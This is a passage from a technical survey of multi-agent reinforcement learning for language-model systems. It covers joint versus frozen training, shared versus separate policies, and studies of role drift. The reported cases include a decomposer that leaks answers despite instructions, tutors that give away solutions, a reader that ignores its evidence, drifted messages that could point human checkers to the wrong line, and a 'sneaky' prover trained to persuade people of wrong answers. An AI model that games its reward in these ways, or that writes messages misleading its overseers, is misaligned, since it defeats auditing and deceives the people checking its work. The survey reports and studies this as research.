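3. The program tests each copy on a sample of the hard problems.
4. Every problem in a set receives the same reward, which is the copy's accuracy minus the student's accuracy before practising.
5. The student goes back to its earlier weights, unless the average reward has been high enough to keep the improved copy.

A student trained only on hard problems from MATH solved 9.6% of held-out hard problems at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the teacher's problems to its training raised this by 9.3 points. Allowing four times as many attempts per problem in training, without the teacher's problems, raised it by only 2.8 points.

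Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers with a difficulty reward. These teachers' students did worse on average, and one of the three teachers produced little or no progress. The questions also became repetitive. By one measure, a sample of 128 contained about 11 distinct concepts, compared with 32 to 35 for teachers rewarded for the student's improvement. Yet 55% of the difficulty-trained teachers' problems had fully correct answers, compared with 33% of the problems that had helped the student most under SOAR. Grading each problem for correctness would therefore have favoured the less useful set. An untrained teacher's questions sometimes worked as well as a trained one's, so training mainly made good results more reliable.

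Measuring improvement takes a lot of compute because each reward requires training a model. *CompassPlay* rebuilt SOAR for a coding experiment, where each step required 16 short training runs and 17 evaluations. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, more than 200 steps took with the cosine reward. Accuracy ended below its starting level, but this was a single run that departed from the original recipe in five ways, so it is better evidence of the method's compute requirements than of its quality. The measurement is also coarse. Each step produced four sets of 64 problems and gave each set a single reward, so a problem that taught the solver something earned no more than the 63 others in its set.

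## Should the downstream model be frozen or trained at the same time?

A question-setter needs a solver that learns, but for a critique writer, a searcher or a planner, the designer can either freeze the downstream model or train it too. Xi and colleagues froze the solver, so the expected reward of a given critique stayed the same throughout training. But the upstream component then adapts to that particular model, including its weaknesses. If the solver ignores short critiques, the critique writer learns to write long ones, even if the solver could have learned to use short ones with a little training.

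Suppose a planner can write detailed or terse plans, and an untrained executor succeeds with 50% of the detailed ones and 30% of the terse ones. With training, the executor could reach 60% on detailed plans or 70% on terse ones. If the executor is frozen, the planner learns to write detailed plans and the system stays at 50%. If both components train, the executor improves, but the planner may stop writing terse plans before the executor has learned to use them, which leaves the system at 60%. Joint training can reach 70% but isn't guaranteed to, even though each component's gradient is correct for the other's current behaviour.

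There are four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | How it works | Value of a given message |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream only | The reader stays frozen | Fixed |
| Alternating | Each component trains in turn while the other stays frozen | Fixed within a phase, different in the next |
| Separate policies together | Each role has its own weights, and all of them change after every batch | Changes throughout |
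| One shared policy | All roles use the same weights with different prompts | Changes throughout, partly because of the upstream role's own updates |

Kimi K2.5 freezes its sub-agents and trains only the upstream component. Yan and colleagues trained their memory system with a single pass of alternating training, starting with the memory-keeper. When all roles share one policy, it learns from every role's data and only one model has to be stored, but an update that helps one role can harm another.

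### Joint training in 36 settings

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared shared and separate policies in three workflows:

- **Generator and evaluator.** The generator writes a solution, and the evaluator returns a verdict and a critique. The generator revises until the evaluator accepts the answer or the turns run out (three in mathematics, two in coding).
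- **Voting.** Three voters answer independently, and an aggregator selects or combines their answers.
- **Orchestrator and workers.** The orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

They trained each workflow on mathematics and on coding, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Training changed only adapters, small sets of weights added to a frozen base model. All roles used one adapter under a shared policy, while each type of role had its own under separate policies, so the three voters still shared one. These combinations gave 36 settings, each trained once. In every setting, all roles received a shared reward for a correct final answer.

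The most informative control was a single model trained to answer alone and then placed in every role of the workflow. If joint training can't beat this control, the designer could simply have trained one solver. The table gives accuracy in mathematics for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, at the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps:

| Workflow | Untrained | Single-agent training, same structure | Joint training, shared policy | Joint training, separate policies |
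|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 28.7 | 48.4 | 50.5 | 57.6 |
| Voting | 31.2 | 50.2 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 32.1 | 58.5 | 52.3 | 55.5 |

Outside any workflow, the same model scored 25.9% before training and 49.9% after.

Training improved the workflow in all 36 settings. But if differences of less than about 2 points count as ties, only the generator-evaluator workflow with separate policies beat the single-agent control. (The shared policy's 2.1-point lead in the table was not statistically significant.) With separate policies, the generator-evaluator workflow led in mathematics at all three model sizes, by 3.3 to 9.1 points, and in coding at the two smaller sizes, but it trailed by 9.0 points in coding with the largest model.

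The roles that wrote solutions ended up weaker at solving problems than the model trained alone. In mathematics, their own answers were 9 to 12 points less accurate, averaged over checkpoints. The shared reward contributed to this because it allows free-riding, where a role is rewarded even though its own answer is wrong. About a quarter of the voters' rewarded outputs were wrong, as were more than a third of the workers'. When Zeng and colleagues scored each voter on its own answer in one extra run, the voting workflow's peak rose from 50.9% to 56.0%.

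The roles that produced the final answer learned fairly simple rules. In the 1.7-billion-parameter runs, the trained aggregator scored about the same as a majority vote. When the synthesiser wrote only an answer, it nearly always returned the workers' most common answer.

### What the generator and evaluator learned

Responses to mathematics problems were cut off at 5,120 tokens. The evaluator learned to send back unfinished attempts, and the generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when it was likely to be right, and otherwise to complete the work on a later turn. At the 1.7-billion-parameter model's peak, 58% of first attempts were cut off, but 89% of the finished ones were correct. The loop turned 293 of the 808 unfinished attempts into correct answers. It corrected none of the 67 attempts that were finished but wrong, and it didn't make any correct answers wrong.

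To find out which component was responsible, Zeng and colleagues replaced the evaluator with fixed rules and gave the single-agent model the same chance to continue:

| Generator | What happens after its first response | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the workflow | Trained evaluator decides | 57.6 | 7,500 |
| Trained in the workflow | Continues only if cut off | 60.4 | 6,700 |
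| Trained in the workflow | Always stops | 38.7 | 4,000 |
| Trained alone | Always stops | 49.9 | 3,300 |
| Trained alone | Continues only if cut off | 55.9 | 4,100 |
| Trained alone, limit of 10,240 tokens | Always stops | 57.4 | 4,000 |

The workflow's lead of 7.6 points over a single response has three parts. Letting the single-agent model continue added 6.0 points, and using the workflow's generator added another 4.5. Replacing the fixed rule with the trained evaluator then took away 2.8, which could be noise. The generator learned something from joint training, although it also took more turns than the single-agent model under the same rule. But doubling the single agent's response limit closed almost the whole gap while using about half as many tokens, so much of the workflow's benefit came from getting around that limit.

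The evaluator mattered more with the smallest model, where it beat the fixed rule by 5.2 points. But with that model, the evaluator often solved the problem itself. In 344 of the 408 cases where the loop corrected a wrong first attempt, the evaluator produced the correct answer before the generator did. With the 4-billion-parameter model, this happened in 34 of 503 cases.

### How the updates are computed

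Separate policies reached a clearly higher peak accuracy in mathematics in seven of the nine comparisons and tied in the other two. But at the last step where both versions were tested, the shared policy was ahead in five of the nine. Two details of the training program help explain why shared policies learned slowly and some separate ones later declined.

The program averaged the loss over the tokens in each output, then over the outputs. Suppose an aggregator writes 100 tokens and each of three voters writes 2,500. The aggregator produces about 1% of the tokens but gets a quarter of the weight, because its output is one of four. Each of its tokens therefore counts 25 times as much as a voter's. Its share of the gradient can be even larger than a quarter, because gradients from different tokens partly cancel, and they cancel more in long outputs. If the tokens' gradients pointed in unrelated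 directions, the aggregator would account for about 74% of the sum of the two roles' gradient magnitudes.

In the 1.7-billion-parameter voting run, the average lengths were 163 and 2,241 tokens, and the aggregator's share was between 76% and 90%. In coding, where both roles wrote about 850 tokens, the share was between 15% and 33%. Under a shared policy, the aggregator's large share in voting leaves the voters with little influence over the weights they use. Giving longer outputs proportionally more weight roughly halved the steps needed to reach the same accuracy, from 281 to 136. With this weighting, the shared policy peaked at 49.2%, close to the 50.9% for separate policies, but later fell by 14.5 points.

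Separate policies remove the competition between roles, but in these experiments they gave some roles more updates than others. Each batch contained 512 runs, eight for each of 64 problems. The program took one optimiser step, a single adjustment of the weights, for every 512 outputs. The aggregator produced 512 outputs per batch and got one step, while the three voters produced 1,536 in total, so their shared adapter got three. Accuracy peaked at 50.9% at step 190 and fell to 40.7% by step 300, as the voters' word choices became more random.

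When Zeng and colleagues used all 1,536 outputs in a single step, accuracy kept rising. It was 54.2% at step 300, 4 points above the single-agent control, then reached 60.9% at step 470 and ended at 58.9%. The voting workflow's tie in the main comparison is thus partly a result of how the program grouped its updates. A plain majority vote over three answers from the single-agent model still scored 57.8%, higher than the workflow's 54.2% at step 300. A single model trained alone with three steps per batch also fell, by 7.4 points, so the decline was not specific to workflows.

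Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, describe a related problem with GRPO's baseline. Plain GRPO compares every agent's reward with the average over all runs, including runs in which that agent did nothing. Suppose six of eight runs succeed, and the system calls its search agent in only four of them, two of which succeed. The overall mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the search agent's outputs get an advantage of +0.58 after a success and −1.73 after a failure. Their average is −0.58 instead of zero. An offset like this makes the updates larger and noisier. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the overall mean and standard deviation, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are those for agent $k$'s outputs, the average squared gradient grows by a factor of roughly

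$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

which is 1.67 in the example. *Dr. MAS* uses each agent's own mean and standard deviation, which brings the factor to 1 and the two advantages to +1 and −1.

The effect was largest in a search system with three separate 7-billion-parameter models for deciding whether to search, running the searches and writing the answer. Under plain GRPO, the system learned to stop searching and averaged 28.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks. Normalising by agent raised this to 43.8%. Using per-agent means alone gave 39.1%, and using per-agent standard deviations alone gave 42.9%. With one shared model, normalising by agent raised the average only from 41.5% to 42.5%. Zeng and colleagues already normalised rewards by role, so this problem doesn't explain their results.

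### When roles need to practise together

In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger benefit from joint training. Their method, AT-GRPO, samples four candidate outputs each time an agent acts, trains on all four and continues with the one that earned the highest reward. Each agent's reward is the team's score plus a score for its own job. For example, a model that writes software tests gets a higher reward when a program known to be correct passes its tests.

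In one experiment, two agents had to find a path across a 10-by-10 grid. A tool agent wrote code to search for a route, and a planning agent checked the result and gave the final moves. With a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, the agents scored 11.0% and 14.5% when trained and tested alone. Combining these separately trained agents gave only 16%, but training them together raised the score to 96%. Swapping the jointly trained models between roles cut it to 6%, so they had learned quite different jobs. A single policy shared by both roles also reached 96%, so separate weights were not essential.

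This fits with the weaker results for voting. A voter does the same job as a single solver, so training it alone prepares it well, but a planning agent trained alone gets no practice at correcting another model's output. The reward for each agent's own job may also have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of practising together. *MAS-OPD* (2026) builds on this set-up with baselines that give a single agent extra turns, GRPO training or both, which helps separate their effects from the benefit of having different roles.

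In a more modest example from retrieval, *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMOA-RAG, which trains a query rewriter, a document selector and an answer generator together. All three use one 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different prompts, while the search engine stays fixed. The roles first learn from examples, then share a reward based on the final answer's word-overlap F1 score. Small penalties discourage the rewriter from producing too many sub-questions, the selector from giving malformed or repeated document numbers, and the generator from writing overlong answers. Joint training raised F1 from 44.7 to 48.3 on HotpotQA, from 43.0 to 46.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 46.7 to 48.6 on AmbigQA.

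Chen and colleagues also left each of the three roles out of joint training, one at a time. Training all three worked best, and leaving out the selector did the least harm. Leaving out the generator, which comes closest to training only the upstream components, led to the slowest learning and the lowest score on AmbigQA. That is a reason to train the generator when only the final score matters, but it doesn't show that joint training produces better queries or document choices. The generator may have learned to make better use of the same documents, as Search-R1 did late in training.

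### Shared or separate weights?

The three projects that compared shared and separate policies agree that neither is always better:

| Project and task | Model size | Shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, mathematics with generator and evaluator | 1.7B | 50.5 | 57.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, coding (LiveCodeBench) | 1.7B | 20.9 | 24.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, mathematics (OlympiadBench) | 1.7B | 39.6 | 35.2 |
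| Feng and colleagues, mathematics | 4B | 59.0 | 61.1 |
| Feng and colleagues, mathematics | 8B | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Feng and colleagues, search | 7B | 42.5 | 43.8 |

The figures for *Dr. MAS* include its correction. Many of the gaps are small enough that another training run could reverse them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that separate weights help when roles do different jobs, such as writing code and writing tests, while roles that both need mathematical reasoning can benefit from each other's data. But that pattern is not reliable. On OlympiadBench, the shared policy led by 4.4 points with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by only 0.2 points with the 8-billion-parameter one.

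The results also show that separate policies need more care. The worst failures in both *Dr. MAS* and the 36-setting comparison came from updates that were badly scaled or too frequent for a particular role, and both projects reduced the damage without changing what they rewarded. However, separate policies allow roles to use models of different sizes. Feng and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter model for deciding whether to search and used 3-billion-parameter models for searching and answering. Performance was nearly the same as with three 7-billion-parameter models, and the estimated cost of running the system was 41.8% lower.

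## Can the final score rise while a component abandons its role?

When Zeng and colleagues trained a generator and an evaluator together, the system with the smallest model became more accurate, but the evaluator often solved the problem itself. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, call this kind of change role drift, meaning that a component stops doing its assigned job while the system's final score holds or rises. They trained two systems on the final score alone, then tested whether the components still did their jobs.

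### Two systems and a test for each

The first system answers multi-step questions from MuSiQue. A 7-billion-parameter decomposer reads a question with some supporting passages and splits it into two to four simpler ones. A 0.5-billion-parameter solver answers these in order. Later sub-questions refer to earlier answers by number, as in "What is the population of #1?" The decomposer's prompt gives this as a good example and warns against replacing "#1" with the country's name.

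The risk is answer leakage, where a message contains an answer that the downstream component is supposed to work out. Cao and colleagues measure it by the insertion rate, the share of sub-questions that contain a name from the answer key. One test question asks which other county borders the county that contains Imperial. The decomposer first asks where Imperial, Texas is, but its next two sub-questions already name Pecos County, which it found in the passages. Pecos County is only the answer to the first step, and the final answer is Crockett County. A high insertion rate therefore doesn't mean that the decomposer usually gives away the final answer.

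The second system answers yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA. One 3-billion-parameter model writes a search query, a fixed keyword-matching retriever finds passages, and another 3-billion-parameter model, the reader, answers. The reader's prompt tells it to use the passages and to say so if they don't support an answer.

To test whether the reader relies on the passages, Cao and colleagues replace them with ones that imply the opposite answer. When the question is whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, the original passages place both in California, and the altered ones place Mount Diablo in Nevada. A reader that relies on the passages should therefore change its answer from yes to no, and one that still answers yes is answering from memory.

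The table gives percentages at the end of training, averaged over three runs. The last column shows results with Role Anchor added, the remedy Cao and colleagues propose.

| System | Measure | Final score only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposer and solver | Accuracy | 55.0 | 29.7 |
| Decomposer and solver | Sub-questions with an inserted answer | 59.6 | 14.3 |
| Decomposer and solver | Accuracy without passages | 5.0 | 8.0 |
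| Query writer and reader | Accuracy | 44.7 | 38.0 |
| Query writer and reader | Accuracy after the passages are swapped | 58.9 | 86.9 |
| Query writer and reader | Accuracy with an unrelated passage | 18.7 | 3.0 |

Training on the final score raised the first system's accuracy from about 24% to 55%. Over the same period, the insertion rate rose from 14% to 60%, and it tripled during a single pass through the data after the fourth pass. Without passages, accuracy was close to zero, so the decomposer was copying names from the passages rather than recalling them.

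The reader changed more gradually. Its accuracy on swapped passages started at 86% and fell towards 51%, the score of a reader that ignores the passages. Such drift also weakens the training of the query writer, because the reader's answers depend less and less on search quality.

### Why the final score favours drift

The decomposer's shortcut raises the final score because the weak solver often can't answer an abstract sub-question but can use a name the decomposer has supplied. The shortcut was also easy to discover, since the untrained decomposer already inserted answers into 13% of its sub-questions despite the warning in its prompt.

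The reader can answer from the passages or from memory, and the retriever sometimes returns wrong passages. The scoring also encourages guessing, because a refusal gets no credit and a random yes or no is right about half the time. Frequent refusals would explain why both accuracies in the table are below 50%, and some of the unanchored reader's advantage may come from guessing when its prompt told it to decline.

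In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between habit and evidence in a simpler setting, training small models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool usually works but has occasionally stopped working for good. After one failure, trying again was still the better choice, and reinforcement learning cut the chance of switching tools from 22% to 10%. After two failures, switching was better, and training raised the chance of it from 56% to 77%. But when the original model almost never switched at the right time, training made switching even rarer. If readers learn in the same way, they turn to memory because doing so earns reward on the training questions. Training on questions where memory is often wrong might make the same reward favour reading, as long as the reader sometimes follows the passages before this training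 starts.

A similar change can happen inside one model. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources, cite them and answer questions. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the share of unsupported claims (those with no citation, or with a cited source that didn't support them) from 16.5% to 31.8%. Chen and colleagues then withheld credit for a correct answer unless the cited evidence supported every claim, and added smaller rewards for the quality and efficiency of the searches. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%, so the model could reach that accuracy without leaving more claims unsupported.

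A component can also abandon its role without raising the score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, examined a planner and a reasoner that take turns and share the final reward. After training, the reasoner often summarised or copied the planner's text, or wrote nothing. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each run's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both succeed, each turn in the shorter run gets twice the weight, and runs in which the reasoner contributes little tend to be shorter. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

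### Role Anchor

Role Anchor compares a model's predictions under two prompts. The role prompt describes the component's job in full, while the neutral prompt leaves out the instructions that define the role. The reader's neutral prompt contains only the instruction to answer concisely. The decomposer's neutral prompt keeps the instruction to write numbered sub-questions but omits the warning against inserting answers.

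Let $h$ be the text so far and $v$ a possible next token. The role prompt's effect on that token is the log-ratio

$$\Delta_\theta(v) = \log p_\theta(v \mid h, \text{role}) - \log p_\theta(v \mid h, \text{neutral})$$

It is positive for tokens that the role prompt makes more likely. (Cao and colleagues call this quantity "role utility", but it is unrelated to a utility reward.) Rearranging gives

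$$p_\theta(v \mid h, \text{role}) = p_\theta(v \mid h, \text{neutral})\, e^{\Delta_\theta(v)}$$

so the role prompt acts by multiplying each token's probability by some factor. Only the relative sizes of these factors matter, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The method therefore subtracts the average effect over a set $C$ of likely tokens, in practice the model's top five:

$$\bar\Delta_\theta(v) = \Delta_\theta(v) - \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{v' \in C} \Delta_\theta(v')$$

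This step is called centring. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning supplies a reference value, $\bar\Delta_{\text{ref}}(v)$. The penalty is the average squared difference between the two over all token positions $t$:

$$L_{\text{role}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{v \in C} \big(\bar\Delta_\theta(v) - \bar\Delta_{\text{ref}}(v)\big)^2\right]$$

Training then maximises the expected final score minus $\lambda L_{\text{role}}$, with one penalty for each component that has a role. The strength $\lambda$ was 0.05 for the reader's system and 1.00 for the decomposer's. The penalty needs no grader, unlike a process reward, which grades intermediate steps. It added about 20% to the training time.

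Centring leaves the model free to improve at its task. If training changes the predictions under both prompts but the role prompt still shifts them in the same way, the penalty is zero. This freedom also leaves a loophole. Suppose the passages support "no", memory favours "yes", and these are the only two likely tokens:

| Stage | "No" with role prompt | "No" with neutral prompt | Centred effect on "no" | Penalty |
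|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80% | 50% | +0.69 | 0 |
| Drift with the role prompt only | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.48 |
| Drift with both prompts | 50% | 20% | +0.69 | 0 |

In the last row, the reader follows the passages much less often than before, but the role prompt still multiplies the odds of "no" by four, so the penalty doesn't detect the drift. The anchored reader scored 87% on swapped passages, so it evidently didn't drift this way. But a low penalty doesn't prove that a component is doing its job, so a separate test is still necessary.

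The method also assumes that the role prompt works before training, because the anchor can only preserve an effect the prompt already has. Before training, the prompt raised the reader's accuracy on swapped passages from 58% to 66% and lowered the decomposer's insertion rate from 21% to 13%.

Cao and colleagues also argue that the anchor redirects learning rather than suppressing it. They define a drift direction as the average weight update during the epochs when unanchored training drifted most. Unanchored updates aligned with this direction, and anchored ones hardly did. But the direction was itself computed from unanchored updates, which contain any useful learning as well as the drift. The result therefore shows that anchored training took a different path, but not that the anchor blocked only the harmful part.

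Role Anchor requires trainable weights and access to token probabilities, so it cannot be used with models available only through a commercial interface. For systems built on such models, *ATC* (2026) proposes a drift score that combines how far an agent's output strays from its assigned role, how closely the output resembles another agent's role, and whether it breaks rules about style and behaviour.

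Roles can also fail without any such training. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Su, 2026) tests agents that write a final decision or report from subordinates' material, and changes that material to see how the output changes. Across eight models, the senior agents followed a majority of generic reviews in up to 71% of decisions and left out witnesses' stated limitations in up to 65% of cited claims, but they adopted a planted procedural error in only 2.9% of rulings. A poor result on a role test after reinforcement learning is therefore evidence of drift only if the same component did better before it.

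### How much of the gain came from leaked answers?

Cao and colleagues report that 86% of the decomposer's gain, plus or minus 19, disappears under Role Anchor. On average, training raised accuracy by 31.0 points without the anchor and 5.7 points with it, which implies a loss of about 82%. The two percentages differ because the 86% averages the percentage lost in each of the three runs, while the 82% compares the average gains. For example, if one run's gain fell from 20 points to 0 and another's from 40 to 12, the losses would be 100% and 70%, which average 85%, but the combined loss would be 48 of 60 points, or 80%.

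Both figures are rough estimates. The test set had 200 questions, so a single run's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, more than half of the remaining 5.7-point gain. The comparison of anchor strengths also gives an accuracy of 35%, rather than 29.7%, at the strength used in the main result. With that accuracy, the remaining gain would be about 11 points and the loss would be closer to 65%.

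The reader's figures vary too. Without the anchor, its accuracy on swapped passages is 54% in the text, 58.9% in the main table and 75% in the comparison of anchor strengths. With the anchor, it is higher in every version, at about 87% to 90%. It is less clear whether the anchor lowers the reader's accuracy. In the main table, accuracy falls from 44.7% to 38.0% with the anchor, but in the comparison of anchor strengths, the weakest anchor raises it from 34% to 41%.

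A bigger problem is that leakage may not account for all of the lost gain. As the anchor got stronger, the decomposer inserted fewer answers, but the system's accuracy was lowest at middle strengths and partly recovered at the highest. If leakage were all that mattered, accuracy should have kept falling. The anchor resists any change in the role prompt's effect, including changes that would make the sub-questions better. Cao and colleagues compare it only with unanchored training, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from removing leakage and how much from blocking useful changes. Penalizing only inserted names would be a cleaner test.

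The result also depends on the solver, which Cao and colleagues deliberately made weak to increase the pressure to drift. They mention that practical systems often pair a capable planner with a smaller worker, but they tested only one pairing. A stronger solver would gain less from being told the answer and more from a well-chosen sub-question.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a similar system with a stronger solver. A 7-billion-parameter tutor discusses a mathematics problem with a frozen 8-billion-parameter student, and its reward is the student's success rate afterwards. The reward falls by a penalty $\lambda$ if any judge model decides that the tutor gave away the answer or was unhelpful. The table shows how much the dialogue improved the student's success rate:

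| Tutor | Student's improvement (points) | Dialogues that leak the solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Trained without a penalty | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| Trained with λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |

Leakage therefore doesn't require a very weak solver. Without a penalty, tutors even broke the solution into trivial questions such as "2+3=?", despite instructions not to give it away. A penalty of 0.5 reduced leakage to slightly below the untrained level and preserved most of the benefit. Training with it added 19.6 points to the untrained tutor's result, compared with 24.9 without a penalty, a loss of 21%. The strictest penalty removed about 60% of the gain. The tasks and remedies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the tutoring results suggest that the decomposer's 86% is due in good part to its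 0.5-billion-parameter partner.

### Is a better division of labour a failure?

If only the answer matters, the drifted decomposer is better, since its system gets 55% of questions right instead of 30%. The designer guessed at a division of labour, and training may have found a better one. On this view, it makes sense to redesign the system. If a 7-billion-parameter model can find the answers in the passages, it may not need the small solver.

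Fixed roles are not always best. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of organising prompted agents across 25,000 tasks. Agents that worked in a fixed order but chose their own roles did 14% better than centrally coordinated ones, though weaker models did better with a rigid structure. The study did not train the agents with reinforcement learning, so it shows only that assigned roles can hold back a capable system.

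Cao and colleagues reply that a designer often needs more from a system than correct answers on the training distribution. Their strongest example is that companies use retrieval partly so that a system's answers change when its documents do. On the questions with swapped passages, which simulate such a change, the drifted, unanchored reader was less accurate than the anchored one (59% versus 87%).

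Auditing is another reason to preserve roles. If the decomposer writes "Pecos County" where it should have written "#1", the record doesn't show how the decomposer reached that name, and nobody can check the step by reading the solver's answer. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether people find errors harder to detect in such records.

They also argue that leakage defeats the purpose of handing work to cheaper solvers, possibly several in parallel. They are right about cost, because the large model ends up doing work meant for the small one. Their point about parallel work is weaker, because a sub-question that names Pecos County can run immediately, while one that refers to #1 has to wait for the first answer.

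Leakage can also reduce accuracy when the solver changes. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions so that frozen solvers of up to 4 billion parameters could answer them. Their reward penalizes rewrites that make the correct answer much more predictable to a judge model. Without the penalty, validation accuracy rose quickly and then declined. The penalty improved final accuracy for all three solvers compared, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. One was a 72-billion-parameter model that played no part in training and could gain little from a much smaller model's answers. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly gives a fixed penalty to any hint that reveals the final answer or a key intermediate calculation.

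Older research gives mixed evidence on whether components that keep to their roles cope better with new problems. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) studied networks made of small modules with names such as "find", "filter" and "count". To check whether all the dogs in a picture are black, "find" should locate every dog and "filter" should keep the black ones. In networks that learned only from final answers, one module often did another's work. The most accurate modular network for images got 71.2% of answers right, but its modules' outputs scored only 0.11 out of a possible 0.89 for agreement with human annotations. Changing the design and giving some modules extra training raised agreement to 0.47 and lowered accuracy to 68.7%.

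Subramanian and colleagues then tested the networks on kinds of problems absent from training. On images, the network whose modules followed their roles least closely tended to do best. On text, they trained the networks on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested them on minimums and "less than". Direct supervision of the modules raised the F1 score from 32.3 to 78.3.

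## Do intermediate messages stay readable and honest?

A component can keep to its role and put no answers in its messages, yet still write text that only its partner can use correctly. Suppose a critique writer and a solver train together, and the critique writer starts writing "line 3" when the error is in line 4. If the solver has learned to correct line 4 whenever the critique contains "line 3", the revisions are as good as before, but a person checking the critique will look at the wrong line.

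The final score is the same with or without this swap. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one relabelling of messages. The changed upstream component $\pi'$ writes $\sigma(m)$ wherever the original wrote $m$, and the changed downstream component $\rho'$ responds to $\sigma(m)$ as the original responded to $m$. The expected score is then

$$J' = \sum_m \pi'(\sigma(m) \mid x) \sum_y \rho'(y \mid x, \sigma(m))\, R(x, y) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid x) \sum_y \rho(y \mid x, m)\, R(x, y) = J$$

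*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studies systems that turn a model's internal activity into text and back. It proves that no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that an outside reader will understand the text correctly.

Researchers call a gradual departure from ordinary language "language drift". Freezing the solver prevents this swap, because a frozen solver will keep correcting line 3. But a confident tone, or a false claim that a teacher has rejected the solution, can still make it try again.

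### Drift between two translation models

The clearest early demonstration, *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), connected a small French-to-English translation model to a small English-to-German one. Both models first learned from human translations of talks, then trained together on image captions in French and German, without the English versions. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German caption. The second model learned to predict that caption from whatever English it received.

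The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The last three rows add two other rewards for the English. A language model trained on Wikipedia text provides one, based on how probable the sentence is as English. Another model provides the other, based on how well the sentence matches the captioned picture.

| Training on captions | English | German |
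|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both models, with picture reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both models, with language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both models, with both extra rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When training rewarded only the German output, the English score fell by more than half. One message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The second model still produced a German sentence about an older man looking at the table, although it gave him a black shirt instead of a jacket. One pair of models used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of 35 captions, though the word never had that meaning in their training data.

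Most of the improvement in German didn't depend on drift. Training only the second model produced about three quarters of that improvement. Both extra rewards improved the German further, probably because the second model already knew ordinary English and could make better use of it.

The language model reward preserved the form of the messages better than their meaning. With this reward alone, the messages looked slightly more like typical English than when the picture reward was added, but they were less accurate translations. When Lee and colleagues kept the picture reward and trained the language model on image captions instead of Wikipedia, the English score was 26.24, close to its starting level.

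### Solutions written for a checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied messages meant to convince a checker. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct.

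The researchers then trained a model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. In each round, they trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained the prover in two roles, set by its prompt. The helpful role was to write correct, convincing solutions, and the sneaky role was to write wrong but convincing ones. They added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for later rounds.

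In the version that worked best, any solution less convincing than its group's average scored −1. A more convincing solution scored its margin above the average if its answer suited the role, and the negative of that margin otherwise.

Over the training rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study that may have had design flaws. If it holds, training also produced text that persuaded people of wrong answers, so text that convinces a small model can also mislead a person. When the verifier's score was the only reward, the prover's accuracy could fall below 20% as it learned to write convincing wrong solutions.

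By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the starting model, and more of the solutions were correct. But they were still correct much less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as about 60% and 80%, respectively.

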